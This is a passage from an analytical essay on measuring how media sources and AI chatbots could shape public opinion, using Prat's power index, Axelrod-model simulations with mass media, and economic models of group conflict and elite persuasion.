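Agreement can also arise because the source copies its public. A newspaper may adopt its readers' politics so that they keep buying it, and source distance will then be small even if w is zero. In Barmettler's study, GPT-5.4's answers in German matched the outcome of 47 of the 48 referenda. Voters had cast most of those ballots before the model existed, so it can't have influenced those votes. Barmettler warns that the model may have memorised results from its training data.

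To estimate responsiveness, researchers need the source to change for reasons unrelated to public opinion, as when a new television channel reaches some towns before others. Economists have found effects on votes this way, though not for every medium.

### Prat's limit on a source's power

Where nobody has measured responsiveness, exposure can still put an upper limit on a source's influence. *Media Power* (Prat, 2018) works out such a limit for elections. It defines a media organisation's power as its ability to make voters choose differently than they would have with unbiased reporting.

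The calculation starts with the source's attention share, a, which is the average fraction of attention that people in the whole population give it. A person who follows only that source gives it 1, a person who follows it and three others gives it a quarter, and a person who doesn't follow it gives it zero.

Kennedy and Prat (2019), in *Where do people get their news?*, give a short derivation. Suppose that with unbiased reporting a candidate would win a share V of the vote. A source then puts all its weight behind the opponent and wins over a share of the electorate equal to its attention share. The candidate keeps (1 − a)V. The source can force a tie if this equals one half, which means V = 1/(2(1 − a)). The winning margin that it has wiped out is V − (1 − V), or 2V − 1, which simplifies to

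power index = a / (1 − a)

The index has a maximum of 1, which it reaches when the source has half of all attention.

Kennedy and Prat illustrate the power index with three equally large groups of voters. One group watches only Channel 1, another watches Channel 2 and reads a newspaper, and the third reads a different newspaper and two websites. Every source reaches a third of voters, so audience figures would make them look equally important. But Channel 1 has an attention share of 1/3 and a power index of 0.5, enough to turn a 75–25 defeat for its candidate into a tie. Channel 2 has an attention share of 1/6 and an index of 0.2, enough to turn only a 60–40 defeat into a tie. The websites each have an attention share of 1/9 and an index of 0.125. If Channel 2 bought the newspaper that its viewers read, their joint index would be 0.5, more than the sum of their separate indices.

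These figures are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the owner cares only about the election, that rival sources don't respond, and that followers neither notice the bias nor leave. Kennedy and Prat also give a version that replaces a with νa, where ν is the share of voters who take the news at face value. If ν is a quarter, Channel 1's index falls from 0.5 to about 0.09.

The gap between the limit and a realistic estimate can be large. A working version of *Media Power* (Prat, 2015) used US survey data from 2012 to calculate that News Corp, the owner of Fox News and the Wall Street Journal, could have overturned a margin of 22 percentage points if each voter remembered only one news item, the assumption that leads to the formula above. Letting the number of remembered items vary between voters in whatever way most helped the owner roughly doubled the limits. Prat then calibrated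 the model with field evidence on Fox News, which implied that about 91% of voters were immune to manipulation. With that many immune voters, the formula reduces the 22 points to less than 2. The ranking of media organisations changed little between versions of the index, so the index is more useful for comparing sources than for predicting what any of them will do.

Kennedy and Prat applied the index to a 2017 survey of more than 72,000 people in 36 countries. In the average country, the leading organisation had an attention share of about 12%. The BBC had the highest share in any of the countries, 34%, which gives an index of about 0.52.

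Prat's index does not use people's opinions. A source with a high index may have an audience that disagrees with it, and a source with a tiny audience may express the most popular view in the country. The index and source distance therefore cannot replace each other.

### Do AI systems count as one source?

Prat combines outlets that have the same owner. By that rule, ChatGPT and its competitors are separate sources. Prat notes that one could also combine like-minded owners, but that deciding which ones to combine is difficult and subjective. Combining three AI assistants with attention shares of 10% each raises the index from 0.11 each to 0.43 together.

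One reason to combine AI models would be that they give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. They converted the answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with related meanings. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between different models' answers to the same request was 0.71 to 0.82. Answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2.

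That comparison makes the models look more alike than they are, because any two answers to the same request share a topic. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed the data and found that answers to the same request typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas. Of these pairs, 20% or 32% scored above 0.8, depending on how different ideas were identified, compared with at least 61% of same-request pairs in the original study. The shared topic therefore doesn't explain all of the similarity.

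Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, and about 80% of the metaphors compared time to a river. Among the answers that used a single metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was only 1.86. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and without human answers to the same request, nobody can tell whether the models are more uniform than people.

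*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compares models with humans, using 2,523 sets of highlights that readers had made in 120 web documents for their own purposes. Across 18 model set-ups from 11 companies, the typical pair of models agreed 2.3 times as much as readers agreed with one another. Models from 2026 agreed with each other about three times as much as models from 2024.

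Other evidence on the trend is mixed. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared embeddings over three years of model releases and found that answers had become less diverse. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 25 measures on models from 2024 to 2026. The distance between models' embeddings fell by 10%, but the distance rose by almost 10% when answers were matched sentence by sentence. The sentence-matching method agreed better with human judgements of meaning. Individual models had mostly become more repetitive without becoming more like one another.

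Metaphors and highlights are weak evidence about political positions, and whether models agree on those positions depends on the question. On the Smartvote questionnaire, Barmettler found that the leading models of 19 families agreed with each other 92.3% on average, compared with 88.6% for politicians of the same party. On the referenda, the models diverged. In German, xAI's Grok voted yes on 6% of the proposals and Meta's Llama on 65%. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models agree on some issues and split on others. For example, every model except the Chinese model DeepSeek held that China fails to respect minority rights.

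AI systems that take identical positions are not a single source for every purpose, because their positions may not change together. If one company changed its assistant's position, only that assistant's users would hear the new one. But a flaw in training methods that all the companies use could shift every assistant's position at once. A modeller should therefore treat the systems as separate sources when studying what one owner could do, and as one source when studying how far a shared bias could spread.

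### How many people get news from AI?

AI systems are not yet a dominant source of news. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people use AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% call AI their main source. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. These numbers come from the institute's annual Digital News Report (Reuters Institute, 2026), which surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets.

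National figures are somewhat higher, partly because the questions differ. About one in seven Americans get news from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center polling reported by the Russian news agency RIA Novosti in *Опрос* (2026). Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, found that a smaller share, 8% of US adults, had asked chatbots about that year's elections. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom found that 21% of adults had got news through AI in the past month. Zhang (2026), in *英调查：约五分之一英国成年人使用AI获取新闻*, a Chinese report on the Ofcom survey, adds that 80% had got news from the BBC.

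News use probably understates exposure, because people also form opinions from answers to other kinds of question. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* covers nine countries, including Japan, France and the United States. In that report, 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*). Some people also see AI news without opening a chatbot. An average of 20% across the same nine countries had seen a bullet-point AI summary of the news in the past week (Simon, 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*).

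There is also some risk of counting the same source twice because, as Zhang notes, much of the news that reaches Britons through AI and social media originally comes from traditional broadcasters. Prat faced this problem with Google News and treated the aggregator as a separate source, because whoever controls an aggregator's algorithm can favour some stories over others. The argument is stronger for chatbots, which also rewrite the stories. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of people used chatbots for news, but only 4% of people said they often or always clicked through to the original.

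These surveys don't report attention shares, but we can estimate them roughly. If 10% of people use chatbots for news and give them a fifth of their attention, chatbots have a combined attention share of 2% and a power index of about 0.02. By that formula, they could overturn a margin of two percentage points if they all favored the same side. If we instead use the 38% who use AI for information, and still assume a fifth of their attention, the margin rises to about eight points. Eight of the 48 Swiss referenda in Barmettler's study had margins below three points.

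## Can the measures give opposite readings of the same society?

Diversity and consensus can stay the same while a population goes from ignoring a source to adopting its entire position. Simulations show this most clearly, because a modeller can strengthen the source gradually and calculate every measure at each step. Many of these simulations add mass media to Robert Axelrod's model of culture.

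### Axelrod's model with a fixed message

Axelrod (1997), in *The Dissemination of Culture*, set out to explain why people remain different even though contact tends to make them more alike. Each simulated person has F cultural features, and each feature can take q different values, called traits. Everyone starts with random traits. The simulation then repeats three steps:

1. Choose a person at random, and one of that person's neighbours.
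2. Count the features on which the two have the same trait. They interact with a probability equal to that count divided by F.
3. If they interact, the person copies the neighbour's trait on one feature where they differ.

*Mass media destabilizes the cultural homogeneous regime in Axelrod's model* (Peres and Fontanari, 2009) gives an example with five features. A person with traits 13255 has a neighbour with traits 13425. They share three traits out of five, so they interact with probability 3/5. If the person copies the neighbour's third trait, the person's traits become 13455. The two now share four traits, which makes another interaction more likely.

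The simulation stops when each pair of neighbours either has nothing in common and never interacts, or is identical and has nothing left to copy. If q is small, most neighbours share something at the start and one culture usually takes over. If q is large, many neighbours share nothing at the start, and the simulation stops with many cultures remaining.

González-Avella, Cosenza and Tucci (2005), in *Nonequilibrium transition induced by mass media in a model for social influence*, added a media message, which is a list of F traits that never changes. At each step, the chosen person consults the message with probability B and a neighbour otherwise. The same rule governs both kinds of contact, so a person who shares no traits with the message ignores it. (F, q and B are the usual letters in this literature. They have nothing to do with fractionalization, the q in the Hill numbers or population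 B.)

The simulation had 2,500 people on a 50 by 50 grid, each with a culture made up of 10 features (F = 10) and 35 possible traits for each feature (q = 35). With no message, everyone ended up with the same culture, which could be any of about 2.8 quadrillion combinations of traits. With a weak message (B = 0.005), everyone ended up with the message's culture. Above a B of about 0.05, the population split into many cultures. As B increased further, the number of cultures grew and the groups that still held the message's culture became smaller.

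Everyone agrees in the first two outcomes, so any measure of diversity or consensus gives both the same value. But the source-aligned share is almost certainly 0 without the message and 1 with it.

The third outcome is more surprising, because a stronger message produced more diversity. González-Avella and colleagues attribute this to how quickly people adopt the message. When the message is weak, they do so slowly enough to pass its traits on to their neighbours. But people who already share a trait with a strong message quickly adopt all of it. They may then have nothing in common with their neighbours, and so can no longer influence them.

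### The largest group and the source's group

Three years later, González-Avella, Cosenza and colleagues (2008), in *Spontaneous ordering against an external field in nonequilibrium systems*, measured two group sizes separately: S, the consensus fraction, and S_M, the share of people in the largest group that holds the message's culture. Their model again had 2,500 people and ten features, but anyone could meet anyone, so S_M is the source-aligned share.

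The model has three phases. When there are few traits per feature, the largest group holds the message's culture and S equals S_M. With more traits, the largest group forms around a culture that has nothing in common with the message, and S is greater than S_M. Above roughly 10,000 traits, no large group forms and both S and S_M are close to zero.

The size of the source's group is easy to derive when people consult only the message (B = 1). A random person matches the message on a given feature with probability 1/q, and fails to match it with probability 1 − 1/q. The probability of failing on all F features is (1 − 1/q)^F. People who fail on all of them never interact with the message. Everyone else shares at least one trait with it and eventually copies the rest, so

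S_M = 1 − (1 − 1/q)^F

With ten features, S_M is about 0.65 at q = 10 and 0.29 at q = 30.

Now suppose that B is slightly below 1. The people outside the message's reach occasionally meet one another, and over time they settle on a culture of their own. Their group contains a share (1 − 1/q)^F of the population. It equals the source's group when that share is one half, which gives

q* = 1 / (1 − 2^(−1/F))

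For ten features, the majority shifts from the source to the rival group when the number of traits rises above q*, which is about 15. This value agrees well with the simulations. With 1,000 traits, the rival group would contain about 99% of the population.

These formulas make it possible to compare two societies that differ only in the number of traits:

| Measure | 9 traits per feature | 28 traits per feature |
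|---|---|---|
| Consensus fraction, S | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Opinion entropy (bits) | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Fractionalization | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Esteban–Ray index (β = 1) | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Source-aligned share | 0.69 | 0.30 |

The Esteban–Ray calculation sets the distance between the two groups to 1 because they share no traits. Every measure that ignores the source has nearly the same value in both societies, even though about 70% of people in the first have adopted the source's culture and about 70% in the second have united around a culture that rejects every part of it.

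### The same result for opinions on a scale

The result might depend on Axelrod's traits having no order, so González-Avella and colleagues repeated the exercise with a bounded confidence model, in which people ignore views too far from their own. Opinions start evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the message is at 1. With probability B, a person consults the message and moves halfway towards it if it is less than a threshold d away. With probability 1 − B, the person instead meets someone else, and both move to their midpoint if they are less than d apart.

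If people consult only the message, it attracts everyone who starts within d of it, so S_M = d. If B is slightly below 1, the rest can gather into a rival group of about 1 − d, so the crossover is near d = 0.5. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, the source's group would have about 40% of the population and the rival group about 60%. When the message was weak, for some thresholds below the crossover, nearly everyone settled in the middle of the scale, too far from the message for it to affect them further. Consensus was then almost complete, but almost nobody held the source's position.

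Other versions of the model also show that a media message can win less support when people consult it more often. In *Mass media and heterogeneous bounds of confidence in continuous opinion dynamics*, Pineda and Buendía (2014) gave half of 1,000 people one threshold and half another, and counted how often more than half the population adopted the message. When both thresholds were fairly wide, such as 0.25 and 0.45, the message won a majority less often if people consulted it 60% of the time rather than 10%.

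*The saturation threshold of public opinion* (Gargiulo, Lottini and Mazzoni, 2008) models a population in which people with extreme opinions are less tolerant of other views, and varies how far each contact with the media moves people. As each contact moved people further, the group that supported the media shrank and an opposing group grew near the other extreme. Consensus and alignment with the media both fell, while the population divided into two distant camps.

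### How much fragmentation does the message cause?

Lucas Peres and José Fontanari dispute part of this account. In their 2009 simulations, with F = q = 5, small grids seemed to stay uniform up to a B of about 0.03, but this threshold disappeared when they ran grids of up to 3,000 by 3,000 people. At B = 0.01, grids of up to 600 by 600 appeared to be heading for uniformity, while grids larger than 1,000 by 1,000 did not. Their fitted formula for small B gives about 260 × B^4.38 separate groups per person. At B = 0.01, that is about four groups among nine million people, which is why nobody had noticed them on a grid of 1,600 people. Peres and Fontanari concluded that even a very weak message breaks up uniformity if the population is large enough.

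The break-up can leave almost everyone in one group. In *The media effect in Axelrod's model explained*, Peres and Fontanari (2011) corrected the rule for stopping the simulations, confirmed the earlier result and measured the groups' sizes. The largest group always held the message's culture, and the other groups had about three members on average. Their formulas imply that a million people with B = 0.05 would form about 500 separate groups, but 99.8% of the people would belong to the group that holds the message's culture.

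The 2005 simulations used the number of groups as their order parameter. By that measure, the million people are highly fragmented. But the consensus fraction and the source-aligned share are both 0.998, and even if every small group had a different culture, the effective number of cultures calculated from entropy would be only about 1.03. The number of groups can rise 500-fold while almost everyone follows the source, because a group of three people counts as much as a group of nearly a million.

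Peres and Fontanari also offer a simpler explanation of why a stronger message leaves more diversity. With F = q = 5, about a third of people start with nothing in common with the message, so they never change if they consult only the message. If they also talk to their neighbours, they may pick up one of the message's traits, and the message can then influence them directly. A higher B leaves less time for these conversations, so initial differences that the conversations would have removed survive. By the same calculation, about 75% of people start with nothing in common with the message when there are ten features and 35 traits, as in the 2005 simulations.

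This explanation doesn't rule out a rival majority. With five features, the crossover formula gives about 7.7 traits. Peres and Fontanari used five traits, so their simulations were in the range where the source's group should be the largest anyway.

Researchers also disagree about where rival majorities can form. In 2008, González-Avella and colleagues found none on a regular grid, where people meet only their immediate neighbours, and concluded that long-distance links encourage them. But Gandica and colleagues found their rival clusters on a regular grid, with B between about 0.2 and 0.8. Their grid held only 1,600 people, so the result may not hold for much larger populations.

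Studies also disagree about whether a very weak media message would unite a population that would be diverse without any media. *Local versus global interactions in nonequilibrium transitions* (González-Avella, Eguíluz and colleagues, 2006) argued that it would if the population were large enough. *Revisiting the effect of external fields in Axelrod's model of social dynamics* (Peres and Fontanari, 2012) found only a modest reduction in diversity. With two features and eight traits, the message reduced the number of groups from about 43 to 36 per 100 people. The paper also tested a message that always repeated the most common trait on each feature. In large populations, this had the same effect as a fixed message, so a source that follows public opinion doesn't necessarily unite the public.

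### Sources that can reach everyone

In all the simulations described so far, some people are never influenced by the source. *Effects of Mass Media and Cultural Drift* (Mazzitello, Candia and Dossetti, 2007) removed that assumption. A person who matches the message on k of F features has a (k + 1)/(F + 1) chance of interacting with it, so with ten features even a person who matches on none has a 1-in-11 chance. The model also changes some traits at random. Under these rules, a stronger message made the population uniform at the message's own position, the opposite of the 2005 result.

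Mazzitello and colleagues compared their model with the monthly number of vasectomies at a clinic in São Paulo before, during and after a media campaign. Both curves rose during the campaign and fell afterwards. This is weak evidence for the model, because they chose its parameters and time scale for convenience, and many other models would also produce a rise and a fall.

The random changes probably did not cause the reversal. The model in *Effects of Mass Media action on the Axelrod Model with Social Influence* (Rodríguez and Moreno, 2010) also lets the source reach everyone, and lets people respond to several neighbours at once. Even without random changes, strengthening the source enlarged the largest group. When people who shared nothing with the source had a one-in-four chance of taking it into account, the largest group included at least 70% of the population.

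*From graphons to real-world networks* (2026) allows a more direct comparison because it applies both rules for contact between people in one model. It reports that when people could influence one another however far apart their views were, a stronger source gathered the whole population around its position faster. When people ignored distant views, two groups near the extremes stayed beyond the source's influence, however strong the source was.

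The claim that stronger media create more diversity therefore holds only if some people are out of the media's reach. The number of such people has to be estimated from data, and Prat's calibration for Fox News suggests that it could be large. However, his immune voters resist the channel because they see through its bias, not because they have nothing in common with it.

The difference between S and S_M doesn't depend on that assumption. *Induced cultural globalization by an external vector field* (Rodríguez, del Castillo-Mussot and Vázquez, 2008) modelled a source that had something in common with everyone. If people had enough confidence in the source's information, they all adopted its culture. With less confidence than that, the population still became more uniform, but in opposition to the source, an effect the paper called negative publicity.

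Zheng and Porter (2026), in *Drift Behavior in a Bounded-Confidence Opinion Model with Media Influence*, studied a population with two opposed sources. Everyone could consult either source, but people were more likely to consult the one closer to their own view. The population always formed one or two large groups, and a large group could then drift gradually towards one of the sources. While a single group drifts, its members continue to agree with one another, so S hardly changes even as their distance from that source falls.

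### What a modeller would get wrong

If a modeller used diversity as the only cultural variable and took a fall in diversity to mean that the source was gaining control, the model would be wrong whenever people outside the source's reach united. At B = 1, with ten features and 28 traits, about 70% of people share nothing with the message and remain scattered among a huge number of cultures. If B falls slightly, these people can meet and form a single group, so diversity collapses even though the source has gained nobody.

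A modeller who tracks only the consensus fraction, S, could also miss a fall in the source's share. As the number of traits rises from 9 to 28, with B just below 1, the source's share falls throughout, from 0.69 to 0.30. Over the same range, S falls from about 0.7 to 0.5 and then climbs back to 0.7, which looks like a temporary division followed by a recovery. S recovers only because the rival group has become the majority. If the model gave the source's owner more political power whenever S was high, the owner would have as much power at the end as at the beginning.

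Tracking S_M alone would avoid both mistakes, but it would miss the scattered 70% uniting. S_M would stay at about 0.30, although the source's owner would now face one large group instead of many isolated people. S_M also leaves out partial agreement. Rodríguez and Moreno counted the individual traits that people shared with the source, and found that when the source was weak, its traits could also spread among people outside the largest group. A modeller who counted only full converts would underestimate the source's influence in such a society.

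## Can theory say which measure should matter?

Axelrod-style simulations show where a measure can mislead, but their agents don't compete for money or office, so they can't show which measure affects power. Two economic models are more useful because they start from what people want and what they must give up to get it. In one, groups fight over resources and policy, and the effort they spend depends on polarization and fractionalization. In the other, a ruling elite needs majority support, and the relevant measure is how close the public is to an even split.

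### Groups that fight over a prize

Esteban and Ray model a society whose groups are already in conflict over a prize that is partly public and partly private. Every member of the winning group enjoys the public part, such as control of the law or of the state religion, in full, however large the group is. The private part, such as oil revenue, is divided among the members, so each member of a larger group gets less. The publicness of the prize, λ, is 1 if the groups compete only for control of policy and 0 if they compete only for money.

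Losers care who wins the public part of the prize, because their loss depends on which group's policy is chosen. The distance dᵢⱼ is how much worse off a member of group i would be under group j's favourite policy than under their own group's. Losers get none of the private part, whoever wins it, so they don't care who does.

Each person decides how much time, money or risk to contribute, and each extra unit of effort is a greater burden than the one before. A group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. In a large population, one person's effort hardly affects the outcome, so selfish people would leave the fighting to others. Group cohesion, α, measures how far people overcome this selfishness, from 0, where they consider only their own payoff, to 1, where they act for the group as a whole.

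A short calculation shows where the two measures come from. Suppose everyone makes the same effort, so that each group's chance of winning equals its share of the population, nᵢ. For a member of group i, the difference between winning and losing to group j is

λdᵢⱼ + (1 − λ)/nᵢ

The private part contains 1/nᵢ because the winners divide it among themselves. People who care about their group also count what every other member stands to gain, which in a large population multiplies the expression by αnᵢ:

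α[λnᵢdᵢⱼ + (1 − λ)]

Group size now increases the incentive to fight for the public part, but it has cancelled out of the private part. Weighting each pair of groups by nᵢnⱼ and adding up gives

conflict intensity ≈ α[λP + (1 − λ)F]

Here P is the Esteban–Ray index with β = 1, and F is fractionalization. Conflict intensity is the average effort per person multiplied by the cost of one more unit of effort. The full formula has two more terms, one with the raw Gini index and one with the number of groups. Both shrink as the population grows, so they hardly matter in a country of millions unless cohesion is almost zero.

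This derivation also shows how the disputed exponent β depends on group cohesion. β is below 1 if small groups are more cohesive than large ones. A β of 0.8, which matched the polarization experts' ratings well, would mean that cohesion rises by about 15% each time a group's size halves.

Publicness changes the ranking of societies. With α = 1 and a distance of 1 between every pair of groups, a society of two equal groups has P = 0.25 and F = 0.5, while a society of ten equal groups has P = 0.09 and F = 0.9.

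| Publicness, λ | Conflict intensity, two equal groups | Conflict intensity, ten equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The ten groups fight harder than the two groups over money, but less hard over policy. The ranking flips at a λ of about 0.71, where 0.5 − 0.25λ equals 0.9 − 0.81λ. This figure depends on the distances. If living under a rival's policy were twice as bad, the ranking would flip at about 0.56.

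Under the same formula, splitting society into more groups of equal size always increases conflict when λ is 0.5 or less. Conflict is greatest with three groups when λ is 0.75, and with two when λ is 1.

The formula is exact in these examples because identical groups make identical efforts, but in general it is an approximation. Esteban and Ray checked it by generating random societies of five groups and calculating the true level of conflict in each. With equal distances between groups, the correlation between the formula and the true level was 0.99 when the prize was entirely private and 0.88 when it was entirely public. The errors came from differences in effort between groups. Members of small groups fight harder than average for a private prize, because each would receive a larger share, and less hard than average for a public one.

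Conflict intensity differs from disempowerment because it measures the effort that groups put into fighting one another, and one of the groups always wins the prize. A modeller could therefore use the formula to work out how much effort a divided society wastes on internal struggle, but not whether the whole population is losing control to an AI company or a broadcaster.

### Evidence from ethnic conflict

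In *Ethnicity and Conflict*, Esteban, Mayoral and Ray (2012) tested the formula on 138 countries from 1960 to 2008. They divided the years into five-year periods and counted a country as in conflict during a period if fighting between the government and an internal opponent killed at least 25 people in any year of that period.

They used ethnic groups, mostly from a list of more than 800 that the political scientist James Fearon compiled. They had no data on how much each group would dislike the others' policies, and past fighting might have caused any such dislike, so they used the distance between languages instead. Spanish and Catalan share seven of a possible fifteen branchings on the family tree of languages, which gives a distance of about 0.04 in the main calculation. Spanish and Basque share none, so their distance is 1.

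Both measures predicted conflict after adjustments for income, population, terrain, past conflict and other factors. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of polarization raised the probability of conflict from about 13% to 29%. The same move in fractionalization raised it from about 12% to 25%. Polarization had the larger effect on wars that killed at least 1,000 people in a year, raising their probability from under 3% to just under 10%, while fractionalization raised it from about 3% to 6%.

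Esteban and colleagues ran a stricter test, checking whether each measure matters where the theory expects it to. They estimated publicness using oil reserves per person for the private prize and the lack of limits on a government's power for the public prize, because control of an unconstrained government is worth more. Polarization multiplied by publicness predicted conflict, and so did fractionalization multiplied by one minus publicness. Once these products were included, P and F on their own no longer had a significant effect. This is better evidence for the theory than the overall correlations, since a general tendency for divided countries to be violent would not produce this pattern. But the comparison is still between countries, and oil-rich or autocratic countries differ from others in many ways.

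The evidence on cohesion is thinner. Esteban and colleagues estimated cohesion from survey questions on topics such as helping others and following social norms, and had answers for only 53 countries. The full formula performed well in their main study. But when they also adjusted for world region and time period in a companion review, also published in 2012, neither product reached the 5% significance level for battle deaths. Both did for a broader index that included strikes, riots and assassinations.

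The choice of groups also affected the results. Fearon's list divides Mexico into four ethnic groups, while a catalogue of the world's languages divides it into 291. When Esteban and colleagues used the catalogue, fractionalization no longer had a significant effect. Polarization still did, but only in the version that accounted for the distances between languages. Opinion surveys have the same problem with their answer options.

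Schneider and Wiesehomeier, in *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars*, had raised similar doubts about earlier evidence that polarized countries have more civil wars. When they counted Catholics and Protestants as separate groups, the United Kingdom's religious polarization rose from 0.14 to 0.55 on a scale that ends at 1. They also argued that researchers should count only the start of each war, because what causes a war may differ from what prolongs it. When they did so, ethnic polarization no longer predicted civil wars, though in some of their calculations it still predicted the start of smaller conflicts. Esteban and colleagues later repeated their own analysis using only the start of conflicts. Polarization remained a strong predictor, while fractionalization mostly lost its significance.

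Ray (2009), in *Remarks on the Initiation of Costly Conflict*, addresses why conflicts start, which the formula was not meant to explain. A society could in theory prevent conflict by compensating every group that might rebel, but people can divide along several lines, such as class, region, religion and ethnicity, and a settlement has to hold for all of them. Ray concludes that having many possible dividing lines makes a society less stable when the prize is private and more stable when it is public. Neither P nor F captures this diversity of dividing lines when calculated for only one of them.

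In *Groups in conflict*, Mayoral and Ray (2022) looked at individual groups instead of whole countries. They predicted that groups in conflicts over private prizes would tend to be small, and that groups in conflicts over public prizes would tend to be large. Worldwide data on ethnic groups supported both predictions.

None of this evidence is about opinions, and the main obstacle to applying it to opinions is cohesion. Members of an ethnic group often share neighbourhoods, organisations and leaders, whereas two people who give the same answer to a survey question may have nothing else in common. If α is close to zero for people who share an opinion, the formula predicts almost no conflict, however polarized opinions are. A modeller who wants to use P for opinions therefore needs a reason to think people organise around them, as they do when a question divides political parties or trade unions.

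Publicness could also change during disempowerment. If people came to live on payments from a state that taxed AI profits, more of politics might concern who gets how much. That would lower λ, so fractionalization would matter more and polarization less, and a model that used P throughout would not reflect the change.

### An elite that needs a majority

Esteban and Ray take people's preferences as given. A newer economic model lets a ruling elite change them. There are two possible policies, which we can call yes and no, and the elite can carry out only the one that most of the public supports. If support is split exactly evenly, the elite can choose either.

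The elite's own preference may change with circumstances. A government might want more immigration during a labour shortage and less during a recession. Suppose the elite gains a benefit of 1 whenever it gets the policy it wants, and shifting support by x costs it kx², where a shift of 10 percentage points is x = 0.1.

If only the present mattered, the elite would pay up to 1 to create a tie. The largest shift worth paying for, which we can call the elite's reach, is therefore the square root of 1/k. At k = 25 the reach is 20 points, so the elite can get its way if at least 30% of people already agree with it. If persuasion becomes cheaper and k falls to 6.25, the reach doubles to 40 points, and 10% support is enough.

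An elite that might want something else later has a reason to act even when it already has a majority. Suppose the elite and 80% of people favour yes, but in the next period the elite is equally likely to want yes or no. With k = 6.25, if the elite waits and then wants no, it will have to move support by 30 points at a cost of about 0.56. As this happens half the time, waiting costs 0.28 on average.

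Two small shifts cost less than one large one because costs rise with the square of the distance. The elite can move support from 80% to 70% now for about 0.06 and, if it later wants a "no", move it the remaining 20 points to 50% for 0.25. The average cost of this plan is about 0.19, the lowest possible, so the elite does best to persuade some of its own supporters to disagree with it.

At k = 25, the same plan would cost the elite 0.75 on average. It would bring only an even chance of an extra benefit of 1, or 0.5 on average, so the elite leaves support at 80%.

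Starting from 60%, the elite moves support to about 57% at either value of k. Cheaper persuasion makes it easier both to act now and to wait. In this two-period example, it leads the elite to intervene in more situations, but does not change how far the elite moves support when it would have intervened anyway. The formal argument that cheaper persuasion speeds up the drift towards an even split treats the value of each future position as fixed, so it leaves out the fact that waiting also becomes easier. In longer simulations that allowed for both effects, the elite intervened from a much wider range of starting points when persuasion was cheap.

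Once support reaches 50%, the elite has no reason to move it again, because it can enact whichever policy it wants without persuading anybody. Half the public always disagrees with it, so the source-aligned share stays at 0.5, the consensus fraction at 0.5 and opinion entropy at 1 bit. A modeller who expected control to show up as growing agreement with the elite would conclude that the elite had gained no control.

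### A rival can reverse the pull

An evenly split public is also easy for an opponent to use. Suppose a rival elite with the same persuasion costs governs in the second period and always wants the opposite policy. At k = 25 its reach is 20 points, so it can overturn any majority smaller than 70%.

Suppose an elite wants yes and starts with 60% support. If it does nothing, it gets yes now but gains nothing in the next period, when its rival will either overturn the majority or already want yes. Raising support to 70% costs 0.25 and puts the majority out of the rival's reach. This protects yes in the half of cases where the first elite still wants it, an average gain of 0.5. Because the gain exceeds the cost, the elite increases consensus instead of reducing it.

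At k = 6.25, the rival can overturn any majority smaller than 90%. Raising support from 60% to 90% would cost the elite about 0.56, more than the gain of 0.5, so it leaves support at 60%. The table compares the elite's best first move in each case, assuming that it wants yes now, is equally likely to want either policy later, and values both periods equally.

| Starting support for yes | Persuasion cost | Support chosen by an elite with no rival | Support chosen by an elite with a rival |
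|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | k = 25 | 57% | 70% |
| 60% | k = 6.25 | 57% | 60% |
| 80% | k = 25 | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | k = 6.25 | 70% | 90% |

In the last column, cheaper persuasion leads the elite to give up trying to protect its majority if it starts from 60%, but forces it to build a larger one if it starts from 80%. Simulations of a long rivalry also produced movements in both directions. Large majorities often lasted while persuasion was expensive, because neither side could afford to overturn them. Once persuasion became cheap enough, neither side could protect a majority, and support converged on an even split.

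It is uncertain whether AI will make persuasion that cheap. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) gives a reason to expect lower costs, but *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that durable changes in public opinion will remain difficult at scale. Durability matters because the model assumes that support stays where an elite puts it. If support returned to its old level before the next decision, an elite would gain nothing by moving its own supporters towards the middle in advance, and could not protect a majority from a rival by enlarging it.

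### How much does polarization have to do with it?

The economists who study this model call an even split maximum polarization. With only two positions, that is correct by every measure of division in the earlier table. But the elite benefits from having public support close to the level at which the policy changes, not from hostility or distance between the two sides.

Suppose that yes needs two-thirds support and that no prevails otherwise. The elite would then want to keep support near 67%, where a small shift in support would get it either policy. At an even split, which is more polarized, getting a yes would require a shift of about 17 points and cost 0.69 at k = 25. Entropy, fractionalization and P would therefore all be below their maximum at the level of support the elite prefers.

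If the cost of persuasion depends on how far each person's opinion has to move, the elite can even prefer a less polarized population. Suppose that people hold opinions between 0 and 1, and vote yes if their opinion is above 0.5. In population B, half the people are at 0 and half at 1. In another population, half are at 0.45 and half at 0.55. The elite in the original model would value the two equally, because both are evenly split. But winning over a no voter takes a move of more than 0.5 in B and only slightly more than 0.05 in the other population. With costs that depend on distance, the elite would prefer the second population, although its Esteban–Ray index with β = 1 is 0.025, a tenth of B's.

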